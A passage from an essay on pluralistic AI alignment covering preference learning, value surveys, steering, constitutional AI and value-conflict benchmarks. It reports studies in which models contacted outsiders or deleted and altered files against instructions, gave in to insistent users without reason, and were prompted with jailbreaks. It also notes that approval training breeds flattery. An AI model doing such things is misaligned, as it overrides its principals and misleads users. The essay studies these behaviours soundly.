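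Developers can at least find out where raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then used "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The experiment tested disagreement between two criteria rather than between groups of people. If groups disagreed, using the bottom of the range would favour answers that hardly anyone rates very low, much as the town could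 judge a policy by its least satisfied resident.

### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who picks one answer over another doesn't record why. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably leaned towards preferences because it was drawn from papers citing four well-known works, mostly about training on human feedback, although those works did shape the field.

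In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed survey responses from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries on how an AI language model should behave. The written answers averaged 40 words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and safety (21%).

The people who asked for truthfulness did not all want the same thing. Most only wrote words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained themselves, some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group pointed to scientific methods such as peer review, and some asked for unpopular truths without "political correctness". Requests for expert consensus and for all sides could lead to quite different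 answers about whether a vaccine is safe. This is a difference in value instantiation, and a reward model that learns only that people like truthful answers will not capture it.

People disagreed about whether they wanted some features at all. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the system will discuss or do, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often because they saw them as censorship. Many people also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which they can't express by choosing between two answers.

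Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, because truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of people asked for. The percentages are weak evidence for this. Someone writing only 40 words will leave out most of what they care about, and a person who doesn't mention politeness probably doesn't want rudeness. The two human coders also agreed only moderately about which values an answer expressed (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The explanations of truthfulness and the open disputes over guardrails are better evidence of disagreement than the low percentages.

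### Three ways to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, instead of one average person. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) summarises three forms of it that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the range of reasonable views. A steerable system adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional system gives each answer as often as people in some population would. The table applies these forms to the town, assuming equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chloe.

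| Form | What Ana gets when she asks about the surplus | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three policies, with the case for each | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and Ana still has to choose |
| Steerable | Patrols, once the system has her profile | She has to reveal her priorities, and she may hear only what she already thinks |
| Distributional | Each policy a third of the time | Two times out of three, the advice suits someone else |

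If each resident follows the system's advice with their own share of the money, steering gives each of them a rating of 0.6 per unit spent. The distributional system gives them an average of 0.33, no better than the indifferent system from pooled training. Matching a population is therefore a poor way to advise anyone, though it is useful for predicting survey results.

None of the three forms determines how the town should spend its surplus. If the council lets an AI system decide, a list of reasonable views doesn't settle the choice, and steering the system requires someone to choose whose profile to use. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. He borrows economists' distinction between a principal, who delegates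 a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An AI system has many principals, including its developer, its users and the people its actions affect. A system can serve Ana perfectly and still be badly aligned for a neighbour who has never used it. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage such conflicts continuously, because no design can remove them.

### Steering to one person's weights

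A developer who wants a steerable system could train a separate reward model for each user, but few users will make thousands of comparisons. It is cheaper to learn a few shared dimensions from everyone and only the weights from each person:

r_i(x) = Σ_k w_ik × g_k(x)

This is the same weighted sum, with the g terms learned from pooled data. If people vary in only a few directions, as assumed in the learnability argument, we could estimate where a new user falls along them from a short set of questions.

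The method fails for people whose concerns are missing from the shared dimensions. Suppose the developer includes safety and freedom but leaves out care. Chloe's remaining weights, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for freedom, become 0.75 and 0.25 when the system rescales them to add up to 1. Ana's become 0.67 and 0.33. The system would then estimate that Chloe gives safety even more weight than Ana does, and would recommend patrols to her, although she most wants home help. Asking her more questions about safety and freedom would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong estimate.

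Even a correct profile is useful only if the model can follow it. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VALUEFLOW* with ten models, 32 values and 500 prompts. They told each model to value something or reject it, either slightly or strongly, and measured how far its answers moved from its usual ones.

The strength of a value in a piece of text was hard to measure. When several language models scored the same texts directly, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value at a rate of 48%. Kim and colleagues therefore had a model rank each answer among five reference texts of known strength, repeated this three times with different texts, and converted the ranks into a score from −10 to 10. Ranking cut the rate of disagreement to 29%, which is still high.

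The models differed greatly in how far instructions moved them. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved on values such as benevolence, even when told to reject them strongly. Qwen3 and gpt-oss moved further towards a value than away from it. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved the most, including away from benevolence and universalism. Whether that is a strength depends on the request, since letting anyone steer a system towards indifference to others hardly makes it safer. The comparison calls for caution because Gemma-3 was also the judge, and it may have recognised its own way of expressing a value more easily than those of other models. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

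The models' answers also shifted more on some values than on others. Their endorsement of conformity barely changed in either direction. Their answers could become more hedonistic on request, but not much less so. Their endorsement of security mostly fell, apparently because it was already so strong that it had little room to rise.

The experiments with several values at once matter most for people like Ana. When the researchers asked for two similar values, the effects roughly added up. When the two values were opposed, the models tended to follow one at the expense of the other, as Schwartz's circle would predict for people. With five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the result, and negative instructions mostly weakened a value instead of reversing it. If this holds for ordinary advice, a model could follow a person's first priority and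 neglect their other values. Such a model would give Ana and Dan the same recommendation because both put safety first, even though Dan's weights are much more even and the two prefer different plans.

Kim and colleagues also used value profiles to predict the most common survey answers of 22 demographic groups. They built each profile from 5% of the data and compared using it with simply telling the model which group it was. For Phi-4, a profile of Schwartz's values raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 57.8%. The gain was about 2 points for Qwen3 and less than 1 for GLM-4, though profiles based on duties did somewhat better for those two models. These gains are small, and people within a group differ so much that a system could predict every group's most common answer and still misjudge most of its individual users.

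### Asking the public for rules and values

Developers can also write down how a system should behave and invite the public to help. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models, a language model compares answers using a short list of written principles, and these comparisons replace many that people would otherwise make. A later version, collective constitutional AI, took its principles from an online forum where members of the public proposed and voted on statements. The forum highlighted statements with support from different clusters of participants, not just those with the most votes.

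Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the results are often too vague to guide anything. One statement was that the AI should always do the right thing, and another was that it should be fun. Nearly anyone could vote for the first, but it doesn't help a system choose between patrols and a refund. The principles also aren't ranked, so when two of them conflict, the model has to resolve the conflict in a way nobody voted on. Still, people can read and challenge written rules more easily than a reward model's scores. The public could also add worked cases to make the rules more precise, though someone would then have to decide which experts or cases to rely on.

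Klingefjord and colleagues propose a "moral graph". A chatbot interviews people about a specific situation, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, and helps them say what they would pay attention to when answering her. One person might want to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda, while another might want to help her find people with more life experience. Participants then see pairs of these values and say which is wiser for that situation. Each judgement becomes an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, and an AI system would follow the values that the arrows lead to.

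The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their value was not ranked at the top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top without anyone naming those people as experts.

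Those figures are encouraging for such divisive questions, but they measure satisfaction with a process. The researchers left training a model for later work, so participants never saw what a system would do with their graph. Asking which value is wiser can also produce the same cycle as voting. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each judged wisdom by their own priorities, the majority's arrows would run from safety to care to freedom and back to safety. The method works best if people can recognise someone else's value as wiser than their own. That seems more likely when they are considering how to advise a person in trouble than how to divide a budget, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach suits win-lose contests less well.

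An AI mediator like the one tested in Britain has the more modest aim of finding a statement that one group will accept, rather than values to build into a system.

### Testing which values a system puts first

Whatever method the developers use, they need to check the finished system's priorities. A chatbot's statement that it values both honesty and kindness reveals as little about its priorities as a survey response that rates everything as very important. The test has to make values conflict, so that serving one means giving up some of another. It also needs matched cases without the conflict, because a system may behave the same way whether or not the values conflict.

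*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tests language models in 128 scenarios where the model works as an assistant inside a company, summarising confidential documents and recording them in an internal log. In half the scenarios, the documents reveal serious wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicines, so obeying the company may conflict with protecting the public. The other half look the same but contain nothing improper. The assistant can also send emails, export documents, and modify or delete files. The researchers ran each of 12 models five times on every scenario, and counted a run as misaligned if the assistant emailed outsiders such as regulators or journalists, or exported, changed or deleted files.

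GPT-5-mini did any of these things in only 0.3% of its runs. Four open models with ordinary safety training did so in more than 40%, and the table breaks down their results. The figures for ordinary documents follow from the overall rates, because the two kinds of scenario were equally common.

| Model | Misaligned, wrongdoing | Misaligned, ordinary documents | Contacted outsiders, wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
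| Mistral-Small-24B | 84% | 11% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 29% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 53% | 42% | 7% |

The matched documents are essential for interpreting these results. Qwen broke its instructions nearly as often when nothing was wrong, which looks more like a poor grasp of the task than a judgement about public safety. Mistral's behaviour depended heavily on what it read, but that doesn't show that it put the public first, because the count includes deleting and altering evidence, which may protect wrongdoers but not the public. Contact with outsiders is a clearer sign of a conflict between values, and Gemma stands out by that measure.

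The researchers also tested versions of these models with much of the safety training removed. Contact with outsiders fell from 43% to 7% for Gemma and from 28% to almost nothing for Mistral, but hardly changed for Llama. So in some models, the training meant to prevent harm probably also causes them to report it against instructions. Keluskar and colleagues don't say which behaviour is right. A regulator and an employer would disagree about that, but both would want to know in advance what the assistant will do. The exact percentages need caution, because the text and tables of *ToolAlignBench* give different figures for some models, and most of the 12 models were small or cheap.

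A second kind of test checks whether a system keeps its initial judgement when the user disapproves of it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 short conversations in which a user asks for advice, reveals a view, and then insists on it without offering any new argument. In one, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user complains that the model is too cautious, and the model then says the plan makes sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted towards the user's view in 73.2% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. When the models changed position, coders judged that there were good reasons for the change in only 18.4% of cases for Claude and 11.2% for GPT-4o.

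These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was already broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. Coders also had to count doubtful changes of position as giving in. The paper's overall score for how well a model handles disagreement is less reliable than these counts. A reply can score above zero only if it marks the limits of its own view. Since 11.6% of Claude's final replies did so, Claude's average could be at most 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21.

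Both models kept their positions most often on questions that facts could settle, and gave in most often on personal and professional matters, where much depends on what a person values. Steering a system to a user's profile therefore carries a risk that accuracy tests won't detect. If Ana says she cares about safety and the system agrees with everything she says next, it may look well aligned with her values even if it is only agreeing with her.

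### A fixed floor or visible disagreement

Kazeev and Phan think pluralism needs firm limits. People say they want accurate and honest systems, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them, so a system trained on approval learns to flatter. Some widely held values also conflict with what AI companies publicly stand for. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In several Arab countries, about nine in ten people say getting a job through personal connections is common. A system that adapted fully to local practice would help people trade favours, which would help keep the practice going.

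*Shared Desires, Different Priorities* proposes that an AI system should aim at competence, meaning results that serve the user's goal, but only within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No amount of usefulness can make up for a lie, so these limits can't be treated as large weights to be balanced against competence. The paper argues that honesty has to be a limit because a system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

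Above the floor, the system should adapt to its users. It can match their language and customs, and it should present the range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. A trade-off counts as real if no outside standard shows one side to be right and the system can serve either side without breaking the limits. The choice between patrols, a refund and home help clearly qualifies. Spizzirri doubts that fixed values can capture what people care about, but could accept much of this approach because the floor leaves most questions of value open.

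One objection is that the floor is itself a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that choosing it is "tradition-bound", but reply that each part can be judged against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the system's own probabilities imply, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This defence is reasonable for claims that someone can check, such as forecasts, but it helps less with the people who all asked for truthfulness and meant different things. For example, measurement can't determine how much space an answer should give to a minority of experts.

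The floor also allows some of the cases that motivate it. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a system could advise a parent on it without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan could say that competent advice must mention the harm to children's development, but they also let the user's goal decide what counts as success, and a parent may care more about obedience. Ruling out such advice requires another value, such as protecting children from harm, and people with different priorities will disagree about how far to take it.

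Vishwarupe and colleagues share this worry about flattery but propose a different remedy. If a system tells Ana that patrols are best and Ben that a refund is, its answers look balanced overall, but neither resident sees an opposing view. The researchers want disagreement to stay visible within each conversation. The system should say where its view is partial and name the values in tension. It should change its position only when the user gives it a reason, not because the user is annoyed.

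This proposal also faces the culture problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a reason. A strict judge might accept only published research, while another might also accept personal experience or a religious tradition. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They suggest scoring the same conversation by several openly stated standards and treating the differences between the scores as information. The same approach could apply to the floor, because people also have to choose its standards of accuracy. Kazeev and Phan partly address this by proposing that developers publish each version of the floor with its rationale and let affected communities challenge it.

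Supporters of the floor can reply that showing every disagreement makes false claims look respectable. If Ana believes asylum seekers will bring crime, but figures from similar towns show otherwise, presenting two views would mislead her. Supporters of visible disagreement can answer that correcting her facts doesn't settle the dispute over the school, and that a system confident of its accuracy may go from reporting the figures to judging who is right.

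Each reply is right about a different part of the dispute. The system should stand by the crime figures however often Ana objects. Once she accepts them, it should tell her that she and Ben still weigh safety, freedom and care differently, and that the figures do not show whose priorities are better. Cases are hard when people can't agree whether their dispute is about facts or priorities, as when one parent sees smacking as a matter of family tradition and another sees it as a proven harm.
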